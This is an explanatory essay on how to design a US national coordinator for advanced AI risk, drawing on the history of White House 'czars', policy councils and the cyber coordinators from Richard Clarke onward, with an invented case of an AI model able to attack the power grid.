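# Designing an effective national coordinator for advanced AI risk

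## What a national coordinator does and why AI risk needs one

A national coordinator is an official who aligns the work of several government agencies on one problem, usually without the power to command any of them. American newspapers call such officials czars. Presidents have appointed them for energy, drugs, cybersecurity and the year-2000 computer bug, and several officials in Washington now hold part of the job for advanced AI risk. This is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI models, which could come from misuse, such as a cyber or biological attack, or from people losing control of a model.

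### Departments and the president's own offices

Most of the US executive branch consists of departments and agencies, such as Treasury, Commerce, Homeland Security and Defense. Congress creates them by law, assigns their duties and funds them. The president nominates a secretary to run each department, the Senate confirms the choice, and the secretary then answers to both.

A much smaller group of offices, the Executive Office of the President (EOP), serves the president directly. It grew out of a 1937 report to Franklin Roosevelt by the Brownlow committee, which concluded that "The President needs help". Congress let him hire six assistants, and he set up the EOP by executive order in September 1939, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Debate Over Selected Presidential Assistants and Advisors* (2014). Some parts of the EOP now look permanent. The White House Office holds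 the president's closest aides. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) assembles the president's budget and oversees how agencies spend. The staff of the National Security Council (NSC) runs the meetings where agencies settle security policy. In January 2021 Congress added the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD).

The president's staff is very small compared with the government it is meant to steer. The White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026) lists 388 full-time posts in the White House Office for 2025 and requests about $79 million for 2027. Ballotpedia's *Trump White House has 411 employees, according to annual report* gives the July 2026 headcount, which includes 46 detailees (employees on loan from other agencies). A coordinator in the White House therefore starts with few people and almost no money to hand out.

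### Line and staff authority

A national coordinator's power to make others act depends first on the law. Pfiffner (2009), in his Senate committee testimony *Presidential use of White House “Czars”*, applied the military distinction between line and staff officials. Line officials can lawfully decide, spend, hire and fire, while staff officials advise and speak for someone who can do those things. A White House aide may carry the president's order to a cabinet secretary but cannot lawfully issue orders of their own. Pfiffner granted that aides make important decisions in practice, but their power is "derivative from the line officer for whom they work", and a decision holds only as long as the president will back it.

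Suppose a coordinator wants the Commerce Department to move ten engineers onto testing AI models, and the secretary refuses. The coordinator controls neither the engineers nor the budget that pays them, and can only appeal to the president. As Pfiffner puts it, czars "can go back to that well only so many times".

A president cannot fix this by declaring that an aide has line authority. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* that anyone who exercises "significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States" is an officer, and the Constitution requires Congress to establish an officer's post by law. When the Congressional Research Service applied that test to Barack Obama's director of urban affairs, it concluded that he might influence many agencies because the president listened to him, but that he had no legal power over any of them.

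The word "czar" obscures the difference. After the 2008 financial crisis, the "pay czar" could approve or reject pay packages at companies the Treasury had rescued, which is line authority over a narrow field. Pfiffner reserved the word for White House staff who don't need Senate confirmation, yet his example of a frustrated czar was the drug czar, whom the Senate does confirm. The looser usage is more helpful because it lets us compare coordinators backed by a statute with those who are not.

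### How a post comes into being

The quickest way to create a coordinator is to announce one, because an announcement needs no vote or new money. On 4 October 2026 Donald Trump wrote on social media that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Sometimes the main reason for such an announcement is to show the public that the president has taken charge.

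An executive order can set out a coordinator's duties in writing. Obama created his Office of Urban Affairs this way, with instructions to coordinate urban policy and to work with OMB on how well federal money was spent in cities. But an order cannot move powers that Congress has placed elsewhere, and a clause in Obama's order left every department's legal authority and OMB's budget role unchanged. A later president can also cancel an order in a day, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main order on AI on 20 January 2025. Congress can also deny such posts funding, and in 2011 and again in 2014 it barred the use of federal funds to pay the urban affairs director and the White House coordinators for health reform and climate. Obama's budget office objected that a president may take advice from whomever he likes.

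The third route is a statute, which only another statute can undo. Congress created the drug czar's office and the post of National Cyber Director this way, and the Senate confirms both officials. A statute can grant powers that an executive order cannot, including some line authority. The drug czar, for example, may hire staff, set their pay and award money for demonstration projects.

### The four jobs

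Coordinators can have up to four jobs, and the National Cyber Director has been involved in all of them. *Leadership Is Needed to Address Cybersecurity Threats and Challenges*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the director's duties. The first job is to be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity. The second is to lead the implementation of the national cyber strategy and check whether agencies are carrying it out. The third is to review agencies' yearly budget proposals and tell agency heads whether they fit the strategy. The fourth is to plan the federal response to a major cyber incident, which the director's office has taken on.

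These jobs make different demands, so a coordinator well equipped to advise the president may be unable to manage a crisis. Advising requires only access to the president and useful advice to give. A strategy has to bind agencies that would often prefer their own plans, and a say over budgets matters little if OMB ignores it. Managing a crisis requires getting answers within hours from people who work for someone else.

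### One dangerous model, many agencies

An invented case shows how these jobs arise with advanced AI. An American company has finished a new model but not released it, and its testers find that the model can break into the control systems of electric utilities and shut down parts of the power grid. The agencies in this case are real, and most of their tasks come from Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

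Someone in government first has to test the model. Under the order, a company may choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide whether the model's hacking skills make it a "covered frontier model". The Commerce Department also has a testing centre, CAISSI (CAISI until autumn 2026), with a budget of $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). So two parts of the government could examine the same model and reach different conclusions.

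Then the utilities need a warning. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, has orders to help local utilities, rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools. The Department of Energy normally leads the government's dealings with the power industry, but Trump's order does not mention it. A clearinghouse under the Treasury is responsible for finding the software flaws and deciding which ones to patch first.

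Banks need electricity too, and some may run the same vulnerable software. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Comptroller of the Currency supervise the banks. The intelligence agencies may know whether a foreign government has stolen the model or is already inside the grid's computers, but will be reluctant to reveal how they know.

The company has no single counterpart in government. The Treasury, NSA and CISA share responsibility for designing the voluntary framework, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISSI, has made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their models. The government also does not always keep to voluntary arrangements. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration required Anthropic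 to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Suppose that on the tenth day CISA wants to tell every utility what the model can do. NSA objects because a warning detailed enough to be useful would also show attackers where to look, and because part of the evidence is secret. Both positions are reasonable. CISA's director answers to the secretary of homeland security and NSA's to the secretary of defense, so their only common superior is the president. The order specifies who decides whether a model counts as covered, but the published text doesn't specify who decides whether to warn the utilities. The National Cyber Director has only a consulting role in each task that bears on the case.

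Another dispute arises on the thirtieth day, when the company wants to give the model to some trusted partners and NSA wants more time. Commerce sides with the company. The order rules out any mandatory licence, so NSA can ask for a delay but cannot use the order to require one. The order also gives no criteria for choosing the partners, so the agencies may disagree about which utilities should get early access. The framework that Trump's officials later wrote may contain an answer, but outsiders cannot check. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House called the framework final on 3 August 2026 without releasing the document, the tests or a starting date.

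Giving one agency the final say would end such disputes but could leave its mistakes unchecked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the one decision the order clearly assigns, because the NSA director both helps set the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. With a coordinator, the agencies keep their powers, but someone below the president makes them meet, hears both sides, and either gets an agreement or escalates the dispute while there is still time.

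Most problems that cross agencies have no czar. Advanced AI is a harder case than most because its harms spread from one agency's field to another's and the time to respond may be short. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a cyberattack that disables a biology laboratory's safety procedures. He argues that AI companies and governments have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and little into working together once prevention fails, so the critical conversations may first take place during a crisis. Nuclear safety and pandemic planning assign response roles beforehand. Mengesha proposes a public registry where companies and agencies would file their response plans. The registry would need an authority to run it, but that need not be a czar. His argument supports settling roles early, but it leaves open whether that takes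 a new official or better use of the NSC staff.

### The case against a coordinator

Some scholars of the presidency think that appointing a coordinator does harm. In the grid case, only agencies such as CISA and Energy have the people and contacts to reach utilities. A coordinator who insists on approving the warning adds a step before it reaches them. If the warning goes out late, the secretary can blame the coordinator, who can correctly reply that he had no authority. One scholar quoted by the Congressional Research Service argues that czars "generally fail to find solutions", confuse lines of authority and demoralise the officials who remain formally responsible.

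In 1971 Senator Ernest Hollings complained that the secretary of commerce could no longer answer his questions on textiles, and that both of them had to ask a White House aide. Coordinators also multiply. A cartoon from September 1942 showed Roosevelt's czars for prices, production and ships squeezed onto one throne, wondering where the new economic czar would sit. Pfiffner argued that with enough czars, someone must coordinate them. The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the national security adviser and the Super Intelligence Force already have overlapping claims to AI policy.

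Much of this objection holds for work that one agency can do alone. Pfiffner advised leaving such work to cabinet secretaries and bringing into the White House only what is central to the president's agenda. The objection is weaker for the dispute between NSA and CISA, where responsibility is blurred even before anyone appoints a coordinator. Without a coordinator, either a busy president has to settle the dispute or nobody does. John Podesta, a former White House chief of staff, defended Obama's czars on similar grounds, saying problems that cut across many agencies need a strong central place where people can agree on one strategy. The claim that czars generally fail needs to be tested against evidence, and it may be true of only some designs.

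The test of a design is whether it gives the coordinator influence, meaning that agencies or the president act differently than they would have without the coordinator. Influence can also do harm, as when a coordinator persuades the government to adopt a bad policy. Five features of the post might produce influence, and each would matter on the tenth day of the grid case. The reporting line determines whether the coordinator can reach the president that afternoon. A statute may give him duties that the agencies cannot dismiss, and a say over budgets gives them a reason to stay on good terms with him. Expert staff let him judge for himself whether NSA's fear is justified. Decision rights are the rules on who calls the meeting, whom the agencies must consult, who clears the warning and who breaks the tie.

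## What studies of past czars measure and find

Much of the academic work on czars came after critics accused Barack Obama in late 2008 of relying on too many of them. The literature is still small, and a good part of it deals with whether such appointments are lawful. The rest is mainly case studies of well-known officials. No study seems to have scored a large set of czars on both the design of their posts and their influence, so anyone designing a post for AI has to rely on a few case studies.

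### Who counts as a czar

The number of cases depends on the definition. Wikipedia lists nearly 100 "czar" titles, according to Government Executive (2023), which called the usage "somewhat squishy" because the label has never been official. Mitchel Sollenberger and Mark Rozell, two scholars of executive power, drew up a much stricter list for their book *The President's Czars* (2012). According to Law & Liberty's *All the President's Czars*, they count only officials who hold "final decision-making authority" over policies, budgets or rules without Senate confirmation. A confirmed official can still qualify if the president adds duties that no statute provides for.

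Their tables run from 1919 to 2011. A Hoover Institution review gives the total number of czar posts under recent presidents: none under Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter, three under Ronald Reagan, two each under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, eight under George W. Bush and twenty under Barack Obama.

Those tables help trace when presidents turn to czars, but they can't be used to find out what makes a czar powerful, because they leave out officials without power. Sollenberger and Rozell asked whether czars are constitutional, concluded that they are not, and proposed ending the practice. Saiger (2011) also took a legal approach in *Obama's "Czars" for Domestic Policy and the Law of the White House Staff*.

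In *All the President's Czars* (Mason Spirit, 2012), Rozell said that the position "somewhat helps the president" with complex duties, but that usefulness doesn't make it constitutional. In 2014, when members of Congress wanted a czar for the Ebola outbreak, Sollenberger and Rozell wrote that czars are "more about optics than substance". Yet their book objects to czars for having too much power. These claims can both be true if they concern different officials. Obama's "auto czar" set the terms of the Chrysler and General Motors bailouts, while many other czars only called meetings.

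### What the case studies find

The main study of what czars do in office is Vaughn and Villalobos's *Czars in the White House* (2015). It covers the energy czar of the mid-1970s, the drug czar of the late 1980s, Clinton's AIDS czar, the three national security czars whom George W. Bush appointed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Obama's domestic czars. Because it includes the drug czar, whom the Senate confirms, its sample differs from that of the other main book on czars. In each case, Vaughn and Villalobos analyse the appointment, the role and the power that came with it. Appointments and roles are documented, but how much power a czar had is a matter of historical judgement, and such judgements are hard to compare across czars.

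They argue that presidents create czars to get around partisan deadlock and navigate a complicated government. It is less clear whether this works. In an earlier chapter on Obama's first years, *The Policy Czar Debate* (2012), they found about as many successes as failures, but still concluded that czars had done Obama more harm than good because resistance to them had grown so strong. That conclusion concerns the political backlash to high-profile appointments, so a coordinator with a less conspicuous title might have done the same work with less resistance.

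Vaughn's 2014 journal article, *The Contemporary Presidency Reconsidering Presidential Policy Czars*, comes closest to a comparison across many cases. In a summary for general readers, Vaughn said he had analysed policy coordinators from 40 years of administrations and found that their success depends on clarity, access, expertise and analysis.

Vaughn uses "clarity" to mean that the coordinator and the agencies both know what the job is. Clinton appointed three AIDS czars, and Vaughn blames their small impact on a vague role and an inattentive president. His example of access is William Simon, whom Richard Nixon brought in to handle the 1973 energy crisis. Nixon signaled his strong support by telling the cabinet that Simon would have authority on a par with Albert Speer's in Hitler's Germany. Expertise covers both the subject and administration. Jerome Jaffe, who ran Nixon's drug abuse office,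 knew as much about illegal drugs as almost any American, but Vaughn says he faltered because he had little management experience. Analysis means time to study the problem before acting, which also gives the coordinator a chance to win over reluctant people.

Three of these conditions overlap with features of the post itself: access with the reporting line, expertise with staff, and clarity with decision rights. Vaughn's list omits a statutory basis and a say over budgets. Some of the examples are also weaker evidence than others. John Negroponte, the first director of national intelligence, is included because critics attacked his lack of experience in the field. That criticism is evidence about his reputation, but it doesn't show whether agencies ignored him. Coordinators who had time to analyse may simply have had easier problems than those who had to act within days.

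Tom Ridge, the homeland security czar after September 2001, told Government Executive in *Three Former Policy Czars Offer Advice for Ebola Point Man Ron Klain* (2014) that "it's tough to coordinate without a checkbook". Ridge didn't have one, but President Bush told his budget director and chief of staff to work closely with Ridge.

Kristine Gebbie, Clinton's first AIDS czar, had no such help. She recalled that the White House gave her little direction and asked only for a weekly report. Staff cuts forced her to borrow people from other agencies. The health department, which had wanted the czar to sit within the department, answered her requests with an undertone of "Why are you messing with me?" Both accounts are plausible and detailed, but they come from people explaining their own records, who have reason to blame disappointments on the design of the job.

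Thad Allen, who took over the federal response to Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans, rejected any general verdict on czars because he thought the right arrangement depends on which agencies have legal standing in a particular problem. When a BP well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, he started from an existing federal plan for oil spills, which provided for a national incident commander with legal authority to direct the company. Asked for the most effective czar, he named Kenneth Feinberg, who, unlike most coordinators, had money to give out, as compensation to victims of the September 2001 attacks and the BP spill.

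Verdicts also conflict because people judge czars by different results. Stephen Hess of the Brookings Institution dismissed the drug czar by asking whether anyone had noticed "major coordination, improvement and better programs". In the same article, Fox News' *Questions Raised About Effectiveness of Obama's Czars*, Kathryn Dunn Tenpas said many interest groups count the appointment itself as a success because it shows that the president cares. The Congressional Research Service cites both the scholar who thinks czars generally fail and another who thinks a czar "sometimes achieves real success", but neither passage includes a count of cases. Solving the problem is also a hard standard for a czar to meet, because drug use might rise for reasons no official controls, even in a year when the drug czar got every agency to change its plans.

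### Policy councils as brokers

Instead of appointing a czar, a president can coordinate policy through the White House's standing policy councils, chiefly the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council. Cabinet members formally make up the councils, but White House aides do the daily work. Both councils have lasted through presidents of both parties since Clinton, which few czar posts have done.

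Nou (2025), in *Presidential Brokering in the Regulatory State*, describes how these councils get agencies to write the rules a president wants. Council staff collect options from across the executive branch, run meetings where the agencies must debate them, and pass unresolved disputes to more senior officials. The formal process uses standard decision memos and successive committees of working-level staff, deputies and cabinet members, but informal working groups are far more common.

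Nou gives examples from three presidencies in which the White House got involved well before the agency had a draft ready for official review. Clinton gave the Domestic Policy Council the lead in carrying out the 1996 welfare law, including a rule that tightened the disability standard for children. Obama's health department made Head Start preschools that missed quality benchmarks compete for their federal funding. In Donald Trump's first term, the two councils helped advance a rule that let employers give workers tax-free money to buy their own health insurance.

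She argues that agencies respond better to this process than to ad hoc pressure from aides, provided they believe the staff are honest brokers who sincerely want to hear every option. An agency that has had a fair hearing finds it easier to accept a decision it dislikes. The process can also stop the White House from talking itself into something foolish. But it is slow and takes up a lot of officials' time, the councils' territories overlap, and the public and Congress can see very little of it.

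The evidence that brokering improves policy is suggestive at best. Trump's first administration often skipped this process, and its agencies lost 192 of 246 court challenges to their policies, or 78%. Nou says skipping it may help explain the losses. The policies may also have been legally weaker to begin with, or the challengers may have chosen cases they were likely to win.

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, reviews significant rules before agencies issue them, which gives scholars many comparable cases. Some were surprised to find that rules from agencies whose politics are far from the president's fare no worse in review. Nou suggests that the policy councils may already have brought those agencies into line. If so, researchers who look only for open fights during review will miss the councils' earlier influence.

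### Four tests of influence

No one can observe what would have happened without a given coordinator, so the best available way to judge their effect is to look for signs that would be hard to explain if they had made no difference. Four such signs apply to almost any coordinator.

The most direct sign of a coordinator's influence is that an agency changed its budget, a rule or a plan. If a coordinator wants ten Commerce engineers moved onto testing AI models, the department's draft budget has no money for them, and the final version pays for all ten after the coordinator objects, that is good evidence. It is not evidence if the secretary meant to hire them all along, so the drafts matter more than the final document. A coordinator can also win the argument inside the executive branch and lose it in Congress. *Presidential Administration in a Regime of Separated Powers* (Mashaw and Berke,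 2018) describes how Trump's White House proposed cutting the Environmental Protection Agency to its lowest budget in a quarter of a century, and how a Republican Congress kept the money close to flat. Gebbie had a small success by this measure, because she got every cabinet department to start educating its employees about AIDS, though few of them had much reason to resist.

A coordinator may also influence the president. A coordinator with this influence sees the options for presidential decisions on the subject, adds or removes some, and gives advice before the president chooses. Decision memos and attendance lists can establish this. Ridge's desk was across the hall from the Oval Office, and early on he gathered other senior officials behind him in front of the press to show that he was now the main White House voice on terrorist threats. That proves he spoke for the president in public,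 but one would need the memos to show that he shaped the president's choices. Gebbie wrote weekly reports and heard little back, so she clearly lacked this influence.

The most demanding test of a coordinator is whether agencies complied when they disagreed. An agency's written objection shows what it would have done otherwise, which researchers usually have to guess. In the case of the AI model that can shut down parts of the power grid, suppose the coordinator sides with CISA and the NSA helps write a warning it had opposed. The president could have brought this about alone, but if he stepped in because the coordinator asked him to, the coordinator had influence. Getting agencies to comply despite their objections is an achievement, because they comply unevenly even with a president's executive orders, according to research Nou cites. A shortage of open disputes doesn't necessarily mean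 the coordinator failed, since agencies that expect to lose may give way before anyone writes down an objection.

A final measure is whether the czar's work outlasted the first person to hold the post, even if the title changed. Ridge's White House job led to a new department with Ridge as its first secretary, so the work continued even though his role changed completely. Obama's health and climate czars did worse. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the White House had quietly dropped both posts two years after Obama expanded the use of czars.

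The survival of a czar's office is, on its own, weak evidence that the office worked. Clinton kept appointing AIDS czars after Gebbie left, but Vaughn thinks none of them had much impact. The test does not apply to a coordinator with a deadline, such as the one for the year-2000 computer bug, because closing that office on time is a success. An office can also outlast everything it achieved. Mashaw and Berke found that Trump undid Obama's executive policies remarkably fast. They attribute the temporary survival of some policies to the political damage that reversing them would have caused, not to legal constraints.

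### Why "predict" is a strong word

There are too few czar posts to show that a particular feature of a post predicts influence. Five features, each either present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and Sollenberger and Rozell count 35 posts from Reagan to Obama. Even if those posts were spread randomly across the 32 combinations, about ten combinations would have no example. To isolate the effect of the reporting line, a researcher needs two posts that differ in their reporting line and match on the other four features. There are 16 such pairings, and a random spread would fill both sides of only about seven, often with a single post on each side. Real posts allow even fewer comparisons because their features tend to occur together. For example, a president who gives a coordinator a nearby office is also likely to provide some staff.

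Thirty-two is the pessimistic figure. If each feature added a fixed amount of influence regardless of the others, a researcher would have to estimate only six numbers, a baseline and one effect per feature, and 35 well-documented cases might give a rough answer. But each feature's effect probably depends on the others. Ridge said that getting things done takes both the president's involvement and control over the flow of funds. A right to review budgets may greatly help a coordinator whom the president backs but be useless to one whom OMB can safely ignore. Each feature is also a matter of degree. Ridge complained that the Ebola coordinator was "two steps removed" from the president, which is somewhere between having access and lacking it.

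Presidents give good posts to problems they already care about, so a czar's success may reflect the president's interest rather than the design of the post, and studying more cases would not fix this. Vaughn observed in Brookings' *Why an Ebola Czar Might Be Just What the Doctor Ordered* that czars tend to be more powerful when the president wanted them than when Congress demanded them. Nixon badly needed someone to deal with the oil embargo. Simon had access and got results, but Nixon's interest could have produced both. Clinton's White House saw AIDS as a distraction from its health plan, and Gebbie felt that her appointment had mainly kept a campaign promise. She might have achieved no more with a desk next to the Oval Office.

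A statute weakens this link, since a coordinator keeps his legal powers even under a president who never wanted the post. Researchers can also compare many appointment laws at once. *Congressional Expectations of Presidential Self-Restraint* (Greenberg and Dearborn, 2025) compares statutes on posts from the FBI director to the director of national intelligence. But it examines whether Congress relied on presidents to refrain from using powers they legally had, not how much influence the officials had over other agencies.

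Scholars also keep studying the same famous czars. Several accounts cover Simon and the drug czar, but apparently none examines whether John Goss, Obama's Asian carp czar, changed any agency's plans. Czars usually become famous during a crisis, when agencies cooperate more readily with everyone, so the well-known cases may make czars in general look more effective than they are. The bias can also run the other way. The Brownlow committee wanted presidential aides with "a passion for anonymity", and historians would find little evidence of what such aides achieved.

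### Comparing successive holders of one post

Comparing successive holders of the same or nearly the same post avoids many of the differences that distort a comparison between, say, an AIDS czar and an energy czar. The subject stays the same, the agencies are mostly the same, and sometimes the president is too.

Nixon had two energy czars in 1973, John Love and then Simon, and Vaughn rates Simon as the more effective. The president and the policy field were the same for both, so neither can explain the difference. But the men themselves differed, Nixon endorsed Simon extravagantly in front of the cabinet, and the Arab oil embargo was already under way when Simon took over, whereas it began only late in Love's tenure. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that Simon's authority made him more effective, since the agencies might have listened to Love too had he stayed through the winter.

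Clinton's AIDS czars make a cleaner comparison because three people held the same vaguely defined job under one president. By Vaughn's account, all three had little effect. Clinton is unlikely to have chosen badly three times in a row, so the problem was probably the post itself or his neglect of it. The comparison can't distinguish between these causes, because the role stayed vague and the neglect continued under all three.

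The drug czar's office has had the same kind of legal basis under several presidents, and Pfiffner judges that its directors have had "mixed success" in coordinating policy. If results vary under the same kind of statute, a statute can't guarantee influence, though it may still help. Pfiffner thinks the usefulness of czars depends on how they behave, above all on whether they work with cabinet secretaries or try to shut them out. Comparing drug czars can't rule out this explanation, because temperament also changes from one director to the next.

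The cybersecurity coordinator's role has been redesigned over a longer period, with coordinators since 1998 and a statutory office since 2021. But the threat has grown over the same years, so a later coordinator may get more cooperation because agencies are more frightened rather than because the role is better designed.

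## Reporting lines and access to the president

A coordinator who cannot give orders has to rely on the president's authority, so the number of people between them in the reporting line matters. Access alone is not enough, because turning it into influence takes several steps, and a coordinator can fail at any of them.

### How access becomes influence

On the tenth day of the grid case, CISA wants to warn every utility and NSA objects. If the dispute reaches the president, it will probably be as a short decision paper with two or three options. The coordinator can't change those options after the president has signed the paper, but seeing the draft a day earlier would leave time to add one, such as a warning that tells utilities which equipment to disconnect without describing the attack.

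Before the paper reaches the president, senior officials meet to debate it and raise points that nobody has put in writing. If the NSA's director says the warning would expose a secret source, a coordinator who is at the meeting can ask which sentence would expose it, instead of relying on someone else to ask.

Suppose NSA and the coordinator disagree over two sentences in a draft warning, and NSA prevails at the meeting to settle it. A coordinator who can reach the president that afternoon can ask him to overrule the agency. No coordinator can do this often, but the agencies know it could happen, and that knowledge probably accounts for most of the coordinator's influence. NSA's director would rather concede the two sentences than defend them in the Oval Office, so the warning goes out and the president may never hear of the dispute. But once agencies have seen a coordinator wait months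 to meet with the president, they have little reason to concede anything.

The 9/11 Commission's 2004 staff statement *National Policy Coordination* describes three levels of security policy meetings that every administration since 1989 had used. The president chairs the National Security Council. Below it, cabinet members meet as the Principals Committee, usually chaired by the national security adviser, and their deputies meet as the Deputies Committee. Working groups report to the deputies and, through them, to the principals. A coordinator's formal reporting line determines the level at which a problem enters this structure. In practice, a coordinator can have much better or much worse access to the president than the formal line provides.

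### Twenty years of cyber coordinators

The White House's cyber coordinators are a good test because their reporting line changed several times while the subject stayed roughly the same.

| Period | Who coordinated | Formal reporting line |
|---|---|---|
| May 1998 to October 2001 | Richard Clarke, national coordinator | To the president through the national security adviser |
| October 2001 to February 2003 | A special adviser for cyberspace security, at first Clarke | To the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser |
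| February 2003 to December 2009 | The Department of Homeland Security | To the secretary of homeland security |
| December 2009 to May 2018 | Howard Schmidt, Michael Daniel and Rob Joyce, cybersecurity coordinators | To the NSC, originally with a second line to the National Economic Council |

The original documents show that Bill Clinton created the first cybersecurity coordinator post in 1998, that George W. Bush abolished its successor in 2003, and that almost seven years passed before Barack Obama filled a new one. Later summaries tend to shorten this history. For example, Frazier (2026), in *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, writes that Bush designated a cybersecurity coordinator and that the arrangement continued under Obama until 2018.

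### Clarke under Clinton

Clinton created the post of national coordinator on 22 May 1998 in Presidential Decision Directive 63, the White House's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (1998). The coordinator would report to the president through the national security adviser, then Samuel Berger. He would be a full member of the Principals and Deputies Committees whenever they discussed infrastructure, and he would chair a group of senior officials from the agencies. He would not direct any department, and he would only advise on budgets. The staff for his national plan would come on loan from the agencies, and their office would belong to the Commerce Department from October 1998.

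A companion directive gave Clarke the counterterrorism job on similar terms. His working group, the Counterterrorism and Security Group, would ordinarily report to the deputies. Clarke testified under oath at the 9/11 Commission's *Eighth Public Hearing* that the post gave him "all of the responsibility and none of the authority".

Clarke's access was much better in practice. The 9/11 Commission staff found that his group effectively reported straight to the principals. He also sat with the secretaries of state and defense in the "Small Group", which Clinton had set up so that top officials could discuss Osama bin Laden without their aides. Clarke often set the agenda and laid out the options, which are the first steps in turning access into influence.

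Clarke testified that Berger and Clinton gave him almost all the support he asked for, including a very large increase in counterterrorism spending. In December 1999, when intelligence pointed to attacks around the millennium, the principals met nearly every day for about a month, and Clarke's group repeatedly got them to push for particular actions, such as pressing Pakistan to hand over suspects. The FBI, which rarely told the NSC staff anything about its domestic investigations, shared information during those weeks, but Berger complained that it withheld terrorism data again once the alert was over. Clarke had good personal relations with the FBI's counterterrorism chief throughout, so the daily attention of cabinet members probably explains why the FBI shared more during the alert.

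Even with this much access, Clarke had limited influence. The principals turned down his plan for repeated air strikes on al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, and he never got his covert aid programme for the Afghan factions fighting the Taliban. He and OMB devised a way to examine counterterrorism spending across the government, but the CIA's money went through separate procedures where he had less say. The agency's regular budget requests for counterterrorism stayed flat. CIA officials told the commission's staff that Clarke kept promising them more budget support but could never deliver it.

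Most of this evidence concerns terrorism, which the commission was investigating. For cyber threats, Clinton's directive gave every department 180 days to write a plan for protecting its own critical systems, and in January 2000 the White House published a first national plan for information systems. The directive also covered physical attacks, but the Congressional Research Service (2002) observed that the work that followed concentrated on cyber protection. Clarke may have caused this focus, since he wanted cyber threats to get more attention, but every agency was also thinking about its computers because of the year-2000 bug.

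Clarke's closeness to the principals caused problems. The deputies and other officials below cabinet rank were not in his group, so they had trouble fitting counterterrorism into the rest of their agencies' work. The Small Group kept few records, and senior officials outside it often had to learn what it had decided from Clarke or their own bosses. Some of them said that he had misled them about presidential decisions or interfered in their chain of command. Whether or not they were right, an agency has no easy way to check a coordinator who claims to speak for the president. Berger said he kept Clarke because he "wanted a pile driver," although several of Berger's colleagues wanted Clarke fired.

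### Clarke under Bush

In January 2001 Condoleezza Rice became national security adviser. She and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, kept Clarke and his core counterterrorism staff but told his group to report to the Deputies Committee, as the 1998 directive had specified. Clarke thought this demoted him from de facto principal to staffer.

On 25 January Clarke sent Rice a list of urgent proposals on al-Qaeda and asked for a meeting of the principals. By his account, he was told that he now reported to the deputies and that it was inappropriate for him to ask for one. Between April and 10 September the deputies met seven times to discuss al-Qaeda, Afghanistan and Pakistan, which they treated as one set of issues. The principals first met on al-Qaeda on 4 September. Clarke testified that reporting through the deputies had slowed the decision "enormously, by months".

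This is a better comparison than most in the study of czars, because the official, his title, the problem and his proposals were nearly the same before and after the change. But the president and his priorities were different. Clarke said that the new administration considered terrorism important but not urgent. Hadley told the commission's staff that it took time to confirm new officials and get them in place, and that going through the deputies would help settle counterterrorism issues in a broader context. Each man had a reason to favor his own account, but neither disputed the dates.

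One episode suggests that the route itself mattered. After one of his morning intelligence briefings, Bush asked for a strategy against al-Qaeda. Rice passed this on to Clarke, who replied that a strategy had been ready since before the inauguration. Clarke testified that the president's request "did not change the pace at which it was considered". If so, even a direct request from the president could fail to speed up the committee process, at least when he didn't repeat it.

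Under the new arrangement, Clarke could still go directly to Rice on operational matters and attend meetings of the principals on terrorism, but the principals held no such meeting for eight months. He also asked to brief Bush on terrorism and cybersecurity. He briefed him on cybersecurity in June, but was told that a terrorism briefing would have to wait until the policy review was finished.

### The adviser with two superiors

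By June 2001 Clarke was frustrated enough to ask for another job. He proposed a new post on cybersecurity, and Rice's team agreed that he would move to it on 1 October. This plan predated the attacks of 11 September, although the announcement on 9 October made the post look like a response to them.

The White House's *Fact Sheet on New Counter-Terrorism and CyberSpace Positions* (2001) called Clarke the president's principal adviser on cyberspace security and said he would report to both the national security adviser and Tom Ridge, the new homeland security adviser. Ridge announced the appointment one day after starting his own job, according to eWeek's *Appointment Shows Net A Big Part of Homeland Security* (2001).

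A second superior gives a coordinator two routes to the president. But each superior may assume the other is handling a matter, and when they disagree, the coordinator has to settle their dispute before pressing his own case. The same fact sheet divided the reporting lines more carefully for General Wayne Downing, the new counterterrorism director, who reported to Rice in general and to Ridge on matters inside the United States. Clarke reported to both on the same matters, perhaps because computer networks don't divide neatly into foreign and domestic.

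The White House's *Critical Infrastructure Protection in the Information Age* (2001), Bush's executive order of 16 October, made Clarke chair of a board of more than twenty senior officials. He could call its meetings and set its agenda, and agencies had to make "all reasonable efforts" to keep him informed. But he could only propose policies to the officials responsible for them. Other agencies supplied the chairs of the board's ten standing committees. OMB chaired the committee on the government's own computers, and OMB's director remained responsible for their security. According to Route Fifty's *Bush establishes cybersecurity board* (2001), Clarke gained somewhat more authority and staff, while OMB's director got overall responsibility for government-wide policy.

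Clarke's main product was the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, which the White House published in February 2003, just after he left. On 28 February, Bush signed an order that dissolved the board, the special adviser's post and its staff, according to The IT Law Wiki. The post had lasted less than seventeen months. The strategy survived the office, so Clarke did better than his office if coordinators are judged by whether their work outlasts them.

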